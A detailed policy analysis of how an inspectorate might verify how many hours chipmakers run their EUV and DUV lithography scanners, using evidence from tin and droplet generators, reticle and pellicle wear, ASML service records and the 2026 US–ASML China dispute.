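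Tin recycling could help the inspectorate if it were openly declared. If a source reused all the droplets the laser missed, and no other tin, purchases of fresh tin would depend on the number of pulses and not on how long the droplet stream ran between exposures. But the inspectorate would have to check the pipework to know which tin was being reused.

### Could an inspectorate track the metal?

World mine production of tin is roughly 300,000 tonnes a year, much of it for solder. If all 314 EUV systems on ASML's internal list produced tin droplets continuously, they would use about 36 tonnes a year, or about 0.012% of that. Nobody could detect a diversion of that size in trade statistics.

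The amounts are also small enough to hide at the fab. A host that doubled the source's firing time from 2,000 to 4,000 hours, and stopped the droplets between periods of firing, would need an extra 26 kilograms of tin, or less than four litres.

Purity would narrow the search only slightly. ASML's *Target material supply apparatus and method*, a patent for a refill system, describes tin ingots that are at least 99% or 99.9% pure, with traces of metals such as lead and antimony. Ordinary refined tin is about as pure. ASML may use purer tin in practice, and oxygen is a particular concern because it forms oxide particles. However, a host could purify its own tin. Another ASML patent describes a furnace that removes oxygen from tin before it enters a source, and a country with an advanced chip industry could presumably build something similar.

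The packaging might be a little easier to track. In the refill patent, each ingot sits in a removable metal carrier, which engineers place in a chamber above the generator. When the tin melts and drains out, lighter impurities stay behind in the carrier, which engineers can then throw away. An inspectorate could number the carriers, seal them and count them as they entered the fab. But a carrier is essentially a metal cup with a raised hole in the bottom, so a good machine shop could probably copy it, or engineers could refill a used one.

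The droplet generator is much more distinctive than the tin. It has to hold liquid tin at very high pressure and push it through an opening a few micrometres wide, and Fomenkov shows the droplets staying within about a micrometre of their intended position. ASML seems to make the generator itself, since its staff profile *Bob Rollinger* describes an engineer in San Diego who works on the generator's design and manufacturing. If most generators come from one company, its shipments are easier to count than tin ingots. A host with plenty of tin but no working generator also cannot make EUV light.

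### How long a generator lasts

WikiChip Fuse reports that generator life rose from about 100 hours in 2014 to over 1,000 in 2019, including a 30% improvement in the last year. Fomenkov, speaking a few months later, puts the average runtime in the field lower, at more than 700 hours. The higher figure may describe newer or better-performing units.

If each generator lasts 700 hours, 2,000 hours of droplets would use about three generators and 4,000 hours would use about six. Generator replacements would therefore give more frequent evidence than the collector mirror does. But if each lasts 1,000 hours, a host that declared 2,000 hours could run for 3,000 on the same three generators. Chance failures would make the count less reliable still. Generator use, like tin use, also depends on how long the droplets flowed, so an honest host that left them on all year would need ten or more generators.

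The 2019 figures are probably too low for current machines, because ASML has changed how engineers refill the generator. Tu and colleagues describe the older procedure, which might take place weekly. Engineers released the pressure, let the generator cool to room temperature, opened it, inserted a bar of tin, closed it and heated it again. The cooling and reheating took several hours, and each cycle risked clogging the nozzle.

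The NXE:3400C has a continuous tin supply instead. In the system ASML describes, engineers put an ingot in a separate chamber, pump out the air and melt the tin, which drains into a tank that feeds the droplet generator. A valve seals off the chamber while they load the next ingot, so the droplets never have to stop. *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (Mayer, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) reports that machines in customers' fabs were already using an automated tin supply.

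Continuous refill helps chipmakers but makes it harder for an inspectorate to estimate how long a machine has run. It removes the weekly stops of several hours, which would have shown up in a fab's production and given a rough count of the weeks of use. It also removes a common cause of damage to the droplet generator, which should make replacements rarer. If a generator now lasts 3,000 hours (an invented figure), a machine that runs its droplets for 2,000 hours a year would need a new one only every 18 months.

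### The 1,000-watt source

ASML's planned 1,000-watt source would use 100,000 tin droplets a second, which would change the tin calculation again. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, the laser system will hit each droplet three times, twice to shape it and once to turn it into plasma. Tom's Hardware reports that the source needs a new droplet generator and a new debris collector, neither of which is in any machine now on sale.

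Neither report gives the droplet size. If the droplets stay at 27 micrometres, the source will use 26 grams of tin an hour, or about 228 kilograms in a year of continuous running. Droplets of about 21 micrometres would keep the flow at 13 grams an hour, even with twice as many droplets.

The droplets will probably have to travel faster as well. Keeping the present spacing at twice the rate would require twice the speed, and so about four times the pressure. An older generator is unlikely to withstand that, so the new source should need its own model. An inspectorate could then tell from generator shipments which kind of source a fab was running.

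That could matter a lot if chipmakers can fit the new source to machines they already own. ASML told heise online that it could not yet confirm whether such upgrades would be possible. A machine with the new source should expose 330 wafers an hour, about 50% more than the NXE:3800E, so a host that upgraded in secret could increase its chip output by about half without exceeding its declared hours. If a fab that had declared only older sources received the new generators, that would be a clear reason to inspect it.

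## What do worn reticles and pellicles say about use?

The collector mirror and the tin supply are evidence of how long the light source ran. The reticle and its pellicle, the thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern, sit further along the light's path, and light hits them again for every wafer the scanner processes. Their wear is therefore closer to a count of wafers, and it could reveal extra output that evidence from the light source would miss.

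However, reticles move between machines, many EUV reticles have no pellicle, and the published lifetimes of pellicles vary enormously.

### How EUV reticles age

An EUV reticle is a mirror with a pattern on top. *EUV masks*, a presentation by Philipsen, Thakare and colleagues from the Belgian research centre imec, shows its main layers. A stack of molybdenum and silicon, like the collector's, reflects the light. A thin ruthenium cap protects the stack, and an absorber forms the dark parts of the pattern.

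Carbon on a reticle once looked like a natural record of use, because EUV light breaks up stray hydrocarbon molecules there and leaves carbon behind. In *Effect of carbon contamination on the printing performance of extreme ultraviolet masks* (2010), Fan, Yankulin and colleagues deliberately grew carbon on a reticle by letting a carbon-containing gas into the chamber. A 19-nanometre layer cut the reticle's reflectivity by about 16%. It also widened the pattern's lines, so printing them at the right size took over 45% more light.

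*Comparison of H2 and He carbon cleaning mechanisms* (2013) gives carbon growth rates of 0.001 to 0.01 nanometres an hour on EUV mirrors in a high vacuum. At those rates, 19 nanometres of carbon would take between 1,900 and 19,000 hours to form, so its thickness would be a very rough guide to how much a machine had run.

Carbon does not build up like this in a modern scanner, which contains hydrogen at a pressure of roughly 5 pascals, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021). The EUV light turns some of the hydrogen into a plasma that cleans the mirrors. Philipsen and colleagues report that carbon grows on a reticle and its ruthenium oxidises during storage. Exposing the first few wafers reverses both changes.

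*Study of EUV reticle storage effects through exposure on EBL2 and NXE* (2020) found the same pattern with a test machine that can reproduce the effect of 10,000 wafers in less than a day. Exposure removed carbon even centimetres from where the light hit, and the carbon grew back once the reticle was stored outside the vacuum.

Carbon is therefore better evidence of how recently a fab used a reticle than of how much. That might occasionally help an inspectorate. For example, a clean surface on a reticle that the host says has been in ordinary storage for six months is a reason to ask questions, although the host could have cleaned the reticle or kept it in a vacuum.

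Cleaning a reticle leaves more lasting damage. A particle on a bare reticle prints the same defect on every field, so the fab has to remove it. Fomenkov gives ASML's target as less than one new particle per 10,000 wafer exposures. Chen's *Mask Contamination* reports that the memory maker Micron recently assumed one per 20,000 exposures, or about two weeks of production.

Chen also reports that cleaning can damage EUV reticles. TSMC found that oxygen can pass through the ruthenium cap during cleaning and form silicon oxide underneath, which makes the cap peel. Samsung found that as few as 10 standard acid cleans could change the width of the absorber lines. Chen infers that a fab might have to replace an EUV reticle twice a year.

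At one clean per 20,000 wafers, ten cleans would mean 200,000 wafer exposures. If particles land at random, chance would make that estimate uncertain by about 30%. Uncertainty about the particle rate is a bigger problem, because at one clean per 10,000 wafers, the same ten cleans would mean 100,000 exposures.

Fabs can also greatly change how often reticles need cleaning. TSMC reports that it cut particles from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits by tracing and removing their sources. It also developed a dry cleaning method that replaces the usual water and chemicals, and says that its reticles now last longer. An inspectorate that relied on old cleaning rates would greatly underestimate how many wafers such a fab exposed.

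The reflecting stack also becomes rougher with age. This roughness could be a more durable record of use, because cleaning should not undo it. Philipsen and colleagues list the roughening but give no rate, and they found typical amounts have little effect on printing.

### Haze and line growth on DUV reticles

A DUV reticle is a glass plate that light passes through. Its best-known form of ageing is haze. Under 193-nanometre light, contaminants on the reticle or in the air around it form a film of ammonium sulphate.

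The amount of exposure before haze appears on a reticle depends on how clean the air is. Entegris, a supplier of contamination controls, describes a trial at the Taiwanese chipmaker Inotera where the goal was to expose 20,000 wafers before a reticle's first clean.

Haze is also easy to remove. Levenson, then editor of *Microlithography World*, reported on a machine that vaporises haze with a laser in eight hours, inside the fab and without taking off the pellicle. A host with such a machine could erase the evidence without sending the reticle to anyone else.

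Another change is much harder to reverse. Many DUV reticles have an absorber made of molybdenum silicide, which oxidises under 193-nanometre light in humid air. The oxide takes up more room, so the lines slowly widen. Bartlau, Faure and Wagner (2013), in *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks*, an IBM patent, measured the growth on test reticles and found that it follows a simple rule:

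G = K × √D

G is the increase in line width in nanometres, and D is the total light energy in kilojoules per square centimetre of reticle. K depends on the absorber and the air. At about 20% relative humidity, K was 0.74 for an opaque absorber and 1.77 for one that lets 6% of the light through.

Bartlau and colleagues equate 100,000 wafers with a dose of about 50 kilojoules per square centimetre. The table below shows the growth calculated from their figures.

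| Wafers exposed | Dose (kJ/cm²) | Growth, opaque absorber | Growth, 6% absorber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1.7 nm | 4.0 nm |
| 50,000 | 25 | 3.7 nm | 8.9 nm |
| 100,000 | 50 | 5.2 nm | 12.5 nm |
| 200,000 | 100 | 7.4 nm | 17.7 nm |

Standard cleaning did not remove the growth, so it is one of the more durable records of use on any part of the machine. An inspector who knew the reticle's original line width could rearrange the rule to calculate the dose as (G ÷ K)².

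This estimate is less precise because line growth rises with the square root of the number of wafers, so doubling the wafers increases the growth by only 41%. If an inspector measures 3.7 nanometres of growth on the opaque absorber, with an error of half a nanometre either way, the reticle could have exposed anything from 37,000 to 64,000 wafers.

Humidity matters even more. On another type of silicide reticle, K rose from less than 0.1 to about 5 as relative humidity rose from 0.004% to 10%. Since the dose depends on the square of K, the same growth could correspond to doses that differ by a factor of 2,500. A host that dried the air in its scanners could therefore run extra exposures and leave almost no trace of them on the reticle. Inazuki and Yoshikawa thought it would cost too much to supply dry air to every exposure tool, but a host might pay to do it for a few machines it wanted to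 hide.

The host could also choose a different absorber. *Advanced Binary Film for 193nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32nm Node*, by Nozawa, Shishido and colleagues, reports hardly any change in line width in a tantalum film tested by the reticle-blank maker Hoya, at up to 100 kilojoules per square centimetre, or about 200,000 wafers on IBM's conversion. Silicide is still in use, though, and *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect*, by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), still describes radiation damage to it as a serious problem for chipmakers.

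An inspectorate would have to measure K again for each fab's absorbers and air. IBM's laser pulses were also several orders of magnitude more intense than a typical scanner's, and Bartlau and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the damage.

### How long pellicles last

Pellicles are consumables, so an inspectorate could estimate use by counting replacements instead of measuring wear. It would need to know how many wafers each pellicle lasts.

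In ASML's best-known public test, which Fomenkov reported in 2019, ASML used three pellicles at a source power of 250 watts, one for 3,000 wafers, one for 6,000 and one for 10,000. It found no measurable degradation after 3,000 wafers. After 10,000, it measured changes of between +0.3% and −0.6% in the pellicle's transmission, the share of EUV light that passes through it.

The pellicle had not failed after 10,000 wafers, so the result gives only a minimum life. At 125 to 170 wafers an hour, 10,000 wafers take 59 to 80 hours, but the test probably took over 100 because it used a higher dose than the one those speeds are based on. Because transmission stayed flat, an inspector could not use it to tell whether a pellicle of this type had been used for 3,000 wafers or 10,000.

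More powerful sources are harder on pellicles, partly because they heat the membrane more. Fomenkov (2016), in *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM*, describes heat tests equivalent to exposing 1,000 wafers. All nine uncoated samples survived the equivalent of 40 watts, but only three of five survived the equivalent of 125 watts. With a coating that radiates heat better, all 33 samples survived at the 125-watt level.

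More recent results at 400 watts are much worse than ASML's at 250. Chen reports tests that the Korean company S&S Tech published in 2025. The transmission of a metal silicide pellicle fell from 92% to 90% in four hours, and the pellicle ruptured after five. A coated carbon-nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in scanner conditions.

*EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) gives an industry figure that TSMC would reportedly have to replace its pellicles every three to four days, at over $10,000 each. *Transverse Deflection for Extreme Ultraviolet Pellicles* gives a target lifetime of more than 315 hours.

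| Pellicle | Reported life | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|
| S&S Tech, metal silicide, 400 W | 5 hours | 750 |
| S&S Tech, coated carbon nanotube | 13 hours | 2,000 |
| Reported for TSMC | 3–4 days | 4,500–6,000 |
| ASML test, 250 W | Over 10,000 wafers | Over 10,000 |
| Industry target | Over 315 hours | Over 47,000 |

The conversions are based on 150 wafers an hour, except for TSMC's figure, which is based on a reticle exposing 1,500 wafers on an average day. The conversions are rough because a few hours of continuous light in a test chamber correspond to a longer period of production.

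Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) write in *Multilayered EUV pellicle* that it is hard to make a pellicle membrane that lets through over 90% of the light and lasts for even the basic goal of 5,000 wafers. Nanotube membranes let through more light, and Timmermans, Brems and Gallagher (2024) report over 95% for imec's version. The main weakness of nanotubes is that they are damaged by the hydrogen plasma that keeps the rest of the scanner clean.

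If a pellicle's membrane loses transmission steadily, the loss might show how much exposure it has had. *Investigating the Degradation of EUV Transmittance of an EUV Pellicle Membrane* suggests that oxygen enters through tiny voids in the film and oxidises it. S&S Tech's silicide pellicle lost about half a percentage point of transmission an hour, which would be easy to measure. But the inspectorate would need a separate wear rate for each kind of membrane and each source power.

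### Who makes pellicles

Several companies could supply a host with pellicles, so an inspectorate would have to collect shipment records from all of them. ASML developed two generations of pellicle, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. Mitsui Chemicals is working with imec to bring nanotube pellicles to market, and Optics and Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography Component* gives 2025–26 as the target for commercial production. Canatu has been developing nanotube membranes with imec since 2015, according to its *EUV pellicles*.

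A chipmaker can also make its own pellicles. In *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, Shilov (2024) reports TSMC's claim that its in-house pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones and expose 4.5 times as many wafers. TSMC gave no absolute figures, so nobody outside the company can work out how many wafers it exposed from the number of pellicles it used. Nenni says in a forum post, *TSMC Repurposing Old Fabs to Bring EUV Pellicle Production In-House*, that the company is converting an old fab to make them. If a host made its own pellicles, the inspectorate would have no supplier's records to compare with the host's accounts.

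It is unclear how many EUV layers use pellicles. TSMC has said it chose reticles without them to avoid losing light, and Chen reports that EUV users generally don't use them. TSMC's work on its own pellicles suggests it uses them for some layers or plans to.

Pellicles slow a scanner because they block some of its light. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) reports that in ASML's tests at about 246 watts, a scanner exposed 140 wafers an hour without a pellicle and 116 with one. A host could therefore expose its undeclared wafers about 20% faster, and use no extra pellicles, by leaving the reticles bare, although more particles would reach the pattern and ruin some of the chips.

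### From pellicles to wafer exposures

A fab can load a reticle into any compatible scanner that is free. The wear on a reticle, or the number of pellicles fitted to it over time, therefore reflects how many times the fab has exposed one layer of one product across all its scanners. This evidence cannot show that a particular scanner ran too long.

Adding up the exposures of every EUV reticle in a fab gives the total for all its EUV scanners. If an agreement capped that total, reticles moving between machines would not matter.

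Suppose a host declares 2,000 hours of use in a year on each of two scanners. At 150 wafers an hour, the two scanners together make 600,000 wafer exposures. If the fab makes a single chip design with 20 EUV layers, that is enough for 30,000 finished wafers. Each of the 20 reticles is used once per wafer, so each makes 30,000 exposures. If a pellicle lasts 6,000 wafers, each reticle uses five that year, and the fab replaces 100 in total.

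The inspectorate sees only the 100 used pellicles and has to work backwards:

wafer exposures = pellicles replaced × wafers per pellicle ÷ share of exposures made with a pellicle

If every exposure used a pellicle, the result depends on the assumed life.

| Wafers per pellicle | Exposures implied by 100 pellicles | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 450,000 | 0.75 |
| 6,000 | 600,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |
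| 22,500 | 2,250,000 | 3.75 |

The last row applies TSMC's claimed 4.5-fold improvement to a pellicle lifetime of 5,000 wafers. An overrun of 3.75 is about the most the scanners could reach if they ran whenever they were available. So based on published lifetimes alone, a count of 100 pellicles is consistent with both an honest host and one that runs its machines all year.

Better data on pellicle lifetimes would help a lot. If inspectors had established that the fab's pellicles last 6,000 wafers on average, to within 20%, then 100 pellicles would imply 480,000 to 720,000 wafer exposures. Inspectors would easily notice an overrun by a factor of 2 but could miss one by a factor of 1.2. Random failures would add only about 10% to the uncertainty, because early and late failures largely cancel out over 100 pellicles.

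Inspectors would still need to know what share of exposures were made without a pellicle. If half of the exposures used bare reticles, the same 100 pellicles would imply twice as many wafers as if every exposure had used a pellicle. As with collector mirrors, a host could replace its pellicles later than it told inspectors.

The DUV reticles for the same chip could provide a check. Advanced chips normally use EUV only for their finest layers and DUV for many others, so each finished wafer is also exposed through the DUV reticles. In this example, 30,000 wafers would widen the lines on an opaque silicide reticle by 2.9 nanometres, and 60,000 would widen them by 4.1.

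Bartlau and colleagues say that advanced reticles typically have to stay within 3 nanometres of their target width. By that standard, one copy of each DUV reticle would be just enough for the honest host, but a host that doubled its output would need replacements.

A whole set of reticles is better evidence than a single one. If the wear on each of 20 reticles gives the number of wafers to within 40%, and the errors are independent, the average is accurate to within about 9%. Errors that affect the whole set, such as a wrong figure for humidity, would not average out. If one reticle looked much less worn than the rest, the fab might have a second copy of it.

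The simplest way to defeat the method is to duplicate the reticles. A host could use a complete second set for all its undeclared wafers and keep that set away from inspectors, so the declared set would show the wear the inspectorate expected. To rule this out, the inspectorate would have to account for every reticle that the host's mask shop or suppliers made.

### What an inspector would see on a reticle

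A reticle shows one layer of a chip at several times its final size, often with multiple copies of the design side by side. Someone with images of a chip's complete set of reticles could reconstruct much of its physical layout.

The pattern also contains the fab's know-how. Chipmakers distort the shapes on a reticle so that they print correctly, and match those corrections to the absorber and the lighting. A competitor could learn from both the corrections and the matching. The design may also belong to a customer in another country, who might object to an inspection even if the host agreed.

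Pellicles raise fewer problems, because once an engineer has taken one off, an inspector can measure how much light it lets through without seeing the pattern. Inspectors should not examine a pellicle while it is attached, because it may not hide the reticle. Philipsen and colleagues cite a demonstration of optical inspection through a nanotube pellicle.

Measuring only the border of a reticle would protect the design but show little about total use. The scanner's blades block light from areas outside the image, so the absorber there should hardly age. On an EUV reticle, the hydrogen plasma might still clean carbon from the border, since its effects reach centimetres beyond the light. The border could then show whether the fab had used the reticle recently.

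A small test patch inside the exposed area would be more useful. It could go in the scribe lanes, the strips between chips where a saw later cuts the wafer, and would receive about the same dose as the circuits around it. Inspectors could measure it through a window in an opaque cover, and the customer could confirm in advance that it revealed nothing about the design. On a DUV reticle, a few lines of a standard silicide would be enough to apply IBM's rule if the inspectorate also knew the humidity.

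Another option is to let an outside laboratory see the whole reticle and report only the estimated number of exposures. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describes a similar arrangement in *Semicon equipment lifetime*. It tests new reticle materials for chipmakers under accelerated scanner conditions and keeps their proprietary information confidential. ASML relies on TNO's assessments when deciding whether to allow a new material in its EUV scanners. TNO does not estimate how much a reticle has been used, but a laboratory with the same equipment could age sample reticles by known amounts and compare them with the host's.

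## What do service visits record, and who holds the records?

Most of a scanner's worn parts can't be seen until someone opens the machine. For an EUV scanner, this is often an ASML engineer, whose visit creates a record outside the host's files. The record can be useful even if the engineer replaces nothing, because it dates a fault and may include readings from the machine's counters.

ASML clearly knows a lot about how much its customers use their machines, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge is independent of the machines' own logs, or whether ASML could share it with an inspectorate.

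### How ASML maintains a scanner

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of one of them, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. Each morning he reads a pass-down report, which lists customers' problems over the last 12 hours and what engineers did about them, then takes his analysis to a meeting with the customer. When a machine is down, first-line engineers work on it in the fab while Alameda studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. If they cannot solve the problem, specialists in particular modules help. Local teams resolve about 95% of issues, and ASML's regional support network helps with the rest.

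Alameda also schedules planned maintenance and uses dashboards and predictive software to anticipate failures. A stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer Support*. Even at 1,000 euros a minute, an eight-hour stop would cost 480,000 euros.

Repairs would be less urgent for a machine with capped hours. A host that declares 2,000 hours a year claims to run its scanner less than a quarter of the time, so it could usually wait a few days for a repair. If it kept requesting urgent help at night, an inspectorate would have reason to ask why. The host might have an innocent explanation, such as running its permitted hours in short, intense bursts.

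Suppliers of expensive machines usually keep spare parts in depots near their customers, with other depots and a central warehouse as backup. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have worked with ASML on models of how many parts to keep in each place. These models need an estimate of how often each part fails. An inspectorate would also want that estimate, but it needs failures per exposure hour, while a planner can manage with failures per machine per year. Depot totals would also hide cheating on a single scanner, because if one of 20 similar scanners doubled its hours, the depot's demand for parts would rise by at most 5%.

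ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a 90% reuse rate for parts returned from customers and its own factories. A replacement part may therefore have been used before, and the inspectorate would need to know how worn it was when engineers fitted it. The inspectorate would also have to examine returned parts before anyone repaired them, because a repair could remove the evidence. ASML is trying to do more repair and reuse locally, which shortens delays for customers, but customs offices will not record a part's trip from a fab to a workshop in the same country.

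### What a work order is likely to contain

ASML does not seem to publish its work orders. Still, an engineer can hardly repair a scanner without recording roughly the following.

| Entry | How it depends on use | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time of the fault | Some faults happen only during exposure | The host and the machine's log |
| Engineers' arrival and departure | Weakly, through the number of repairs | ASML's staff and the fab's entry records |
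| Description of the fault | Wear depends on use, but a power cut does not | The engineer and the machine's log |
| Serial numbers of parts removed and fitted | Strongly for some parts of the light source | The engineer and ASML's stock records |
| Counter readings for pulses, wafers or hours | Directly | The machine |
| Recovery test | Light output falls as the collector ages | The engineer, using the machine's sensors |

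Counter readings are the most direct evidence on the list. If a work order in March records a total of 300 gigapulses (Gp) and another in September records 516 Gp, the source fired 216 billion pulses between them. ASML says its latest commercial sources fire 60,000 pulses a second, up from 50,000 in earlier ones. At 60,000 a second, 216 billion pulses take 1,000 hours. If the host declared 500 hours for the same period, the source ran for twice the declared time, an overrun of 2.

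Once ASML has a copy of the March reading, the host cannot quietly change it. The host could still stop the counter during undeclared runs. To avoid detection, it would also have to adjust the wafer count, the hour meter and any other record that an engineer might compare with the pulse count.

The recovery test shows that the machine works properly again after a repair. For work on the light source, it would probably include a measurement of EUV power. If engineers used the same laser settings each time, they could use the results to track the collector's loss of reflectivity over the year without removing it. After a repair to the laser or a change in droplet size, new results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

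The times of faults could be even more useful than their number. Suppose an agreement required the host to declare in advance which hours the machine would run, as well as the yearly total. Any fault during exposure would then be a small random check on the declared hours. If half of the machine's use were undeclared, about half of these faults would happen outside those hours. The chance that five in a row fell inside them would be 1 in 32.

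A host could respond by leaving the machine broken until the next declared period and reporting the fault then. With so much idle time, it could wait that long. But ASML's engineers diagnose faults from the machine's data, so the host would have to change the times in that data in a way that still let the engineers diagnose the fault.

The total number of visits is much weaker evidence, because some maintenance is scheduled by date, regardless of use. If a scanner gets 12 planned visits a year plus one repair for every 500 exposure hours (both figures are invented), it would get 16 visits in a year with 2,000 exposure hours and 20 in a year with 4,000. Doubling its use would add only 25% to the number of visits. An inspectorate would have to separate repairs that depend on use from routine checks, software updates and upgrades.

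### How fabs classify a machine's time

Fabs commonly use SEMI E10, a standard from the semiconductor industry association SEMI, to record what a machine is doing. The standard divides all time into six states.

| State | What it means for a scanner | Is the source firing? |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers | Yes, with short pauses |
| Standby | Ready to run but not in use | Normally no |
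| Engineering | Running experiments or process tests | Often |
| Scheduled downtime | Stopped for planned maintenance | Only for tests |
| Unscheduled downtime | Stopped by a failure | Only for tests |
| Non-scheduled | Outside planned working time, or out of use for installation or an upgrade | Normally no |

Productive time includes the source's short pauses, so 2,000 hours of firing take about 3,300 productive hours at a 60% duty cycle. An agreement could limit productive hours, which fabs already record, but it would have to limit engineering hours too, because a host could otherwise record some of its production as engineering experiments.

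The hours recorded under the six states must add up to the 8,760 in a year, so a host that hides production hours has to record them under another state. Standby is a less risky choice than downtime, because ASML's engineers know roughly when a machine was down.

Suppose a host declares 3,333 productive hours in a year and ASML's records confirm 900 hours of downtime. That leaves 4,527 hours in which the machine was supposedly idle, switched off or running experiments. ASML's service records would contain little about those hours, unless an engineer working on another scanner noticed the machine running when it was declared idle.

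The standard also defines a measure of reliability that relates failures to use:

mean productive time between failures = productive hours ÷ failures during productive time

If an inspectorate knew the average number of productive hours between failures on similar machines elsewhere, it could multiply that average by the number of failures to estimate productive hours. At 300 hours between failures (an invented figure), 11 failures would suggest about 3,300 productive hours. The host could reduce the failure count by recording failures as planned maintenance. ASML might be able to correct the count, because an urgent call at three in the morning is unlikely to be for planned maintenance.

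### Do service invoices show use?

If ASML charged for service by the wafer, every invoice would show how much the customer had used its machines, and ASML would have a financial reason to check the wafer count.

ASML's *Annual Report 2024* attributes the growth in service sales to a larger number of machines in the field and to higher utilisation at some customers, which shows some connection between service revenue and use. The public evidence does not establish that customers pay for EUV service by the wafer, because a contract in which busy customers pay for more parts and labour would produce the same pattern.

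The price of the machine itself depends on how productive it is, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. This price reflects what the scanner can do, so a customer pays the same whether it runs the scanner for 2,000 hours a year or 7,000.

ASML's total service revenue is also a poor guide, because the company reports service together with upgrades. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* reports that the many upgrades to NXE:3800E machines already in fabs moved a substantial part of EUV system revenue into this category. Its *Statutory Interim Report 2026* again mentions productivity upgrades as a reason for growth. An inspectorate would therefore need itemised invoices. The upgrade items would also be useful, because they would show when a host could start making more chips in the same declared hours.

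An invoice for parts and labour would be better evidence of how much a machine has run than an invoice for wafers or pulses, because ASML knows from its own stock and staff records what it supplied. If an agreement required ASML to charge by the wafer or the pulse, the count would probably come from the machine, and a host that falsified the counter could lower its invoice. ASML would lose money and might investigate, but a host that badly wanted the extra chips could offer to make up the difference privately.

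### How much maintenance do chipmakers do themselves?

ASML may never record the jobs that a host does alone, and it does not seem to publish how it divides the work with its customers. ASML describes its engineers as having a large role in EUV repairs and says that newer, more complex machines still rely heavily on human expertise, even as software takes over more of the diagnosis.

Customers have some means to service their machines themselves. ASML's *Customer support* describes an online portal where they can find up-to-date documentation, computer-based training and software tools for ASML machines. TSMC's patents on refilling droplet generators and draining tin catchers show that its engineers have studied these jobs closely, but not who does them in its fabs.

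The division of work could also change after an agreement took effect. A host might train its own staff to save money, to keep visitors away from its processes, or to prepare for a foreign government cutting off service, a step AEI has proposed for DUV machines in China. These reasons are all plausible, and in each case ASML would have fewer records. The agreement could reserve a few important jobs for ASML's engineers, such as replacing the collector or the droplet generator. It would then need an exception for emergencies, or at least a rule that the host must keep the old part and report the work within a few days.

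### The June 2026 dispute

A dispute in 2026 showed how ASML uses what it knows about its machines to answer a government's suspicion, and how far the government accepts that answer. Bloomberg reported in June that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised a concern with senior ASML executives in a series of meetings. He told them Washington believed that an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Exports of EUV machines to China have never been allowed.

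Anonymous senior officials told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that the equipment allegedly included specialised systems for transporting the machines.

ASML denied all of it, telling Reuters on 19 June that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that equipment, components and technology on its control lists need a licence, and that it enforces the rules very strictly.

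Bloomberg also described the internal ASML presentation that listed 314 working and 26 retired EUV systems, none of them in China. The only one that a Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, ever bought is still in the Netherlands. In the presentation, ASML said that the scanners communicate with it continuously, so it can detect interruptions and abnormal activity. ASML also argued that customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without its help. The company sells a relocation service that includes planning, engineers and the rental of special tools, so it takes part in at least some of these moves.

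ASML added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are roughly the size of a school bus and need constant servicing. The company thought it close to impossible for anyone to move one unnoticed, let alone run one without ASML's knowledge.

The US officials declined to show Bloomberg any evidence because they considered it too sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer repeated questions about whether it had proof, and Gore-Langton found that nobody had made any evidence public. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some industry observers ridiculed the idea.

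ASML's argument is a fairly strong answer to the claim that one of its machines had reached China, because a smuggled scanner would have to cross borders in many large pieces and then work for months without ASML's engineers, parts or data connection. The argument does not cover machines ASML did not build. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which would not appear in ASML's count.

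The argument also does not show how long a declared machine ran. A host that openly owns a scanner has a normal data connection and regular visits from engineers whether it runs the scanner for 2,000 hours or 4,000, and the machine is one of the 314 either way. To find an overrun, the inspectorate has to know how much servicing the machine needed and how much of that was due to use.

The data connection could help more than the other points, because it could send pulse and wafer counts to ASML throughout the year. But those counts come from the same machine whose log the inspectorate distrusts, and they pass through the host's network. A host could also disconnect the machine and blame a network fault or a security rule. An agreement could count every offline hour as an exposure hour unless the host had other proof that the machine was idle. A host that declared 2,000 hours and left its scanner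 offline for another 1,000 without such proof would then have used 3,000 hours of its allowance.

### Could an inspectorate rely on ASML?

ASML knows its customers' machines in detail. It reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025. Its slides from 2023, published by EUV Litho, chart the cumulative number of wafers exposed on customers' EUV machines. Maas and colleagues also counted the machines that exposed over half a million wafers in 2022, which required a figure for each machine. Some of ASML's staff can therefore probably look up roughly how many wafers a particular scanner exposed last year.

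A host that falsified the scanner's data would probably mislead ASML as well. Records that ASML's own staff create are more independent, such as those of parts shipped, hours engineers spent in the fab and the condition of returned modules. They give less information about use, but the host cannot change them from inside the machine.

ASML also has money at stake. Service and upgrades brought in €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 30% of its sales (ASML, 2026). A cap on chip production would probably reduce those sales, and a customer that ran its machines more than it declared would buy more service. ASML might therefore prefer not to check customers' declarations too closely. It would also be reluctant to accuse one of its few large customers. TSMC, the largest, is already angry about plans to raise the prices of EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

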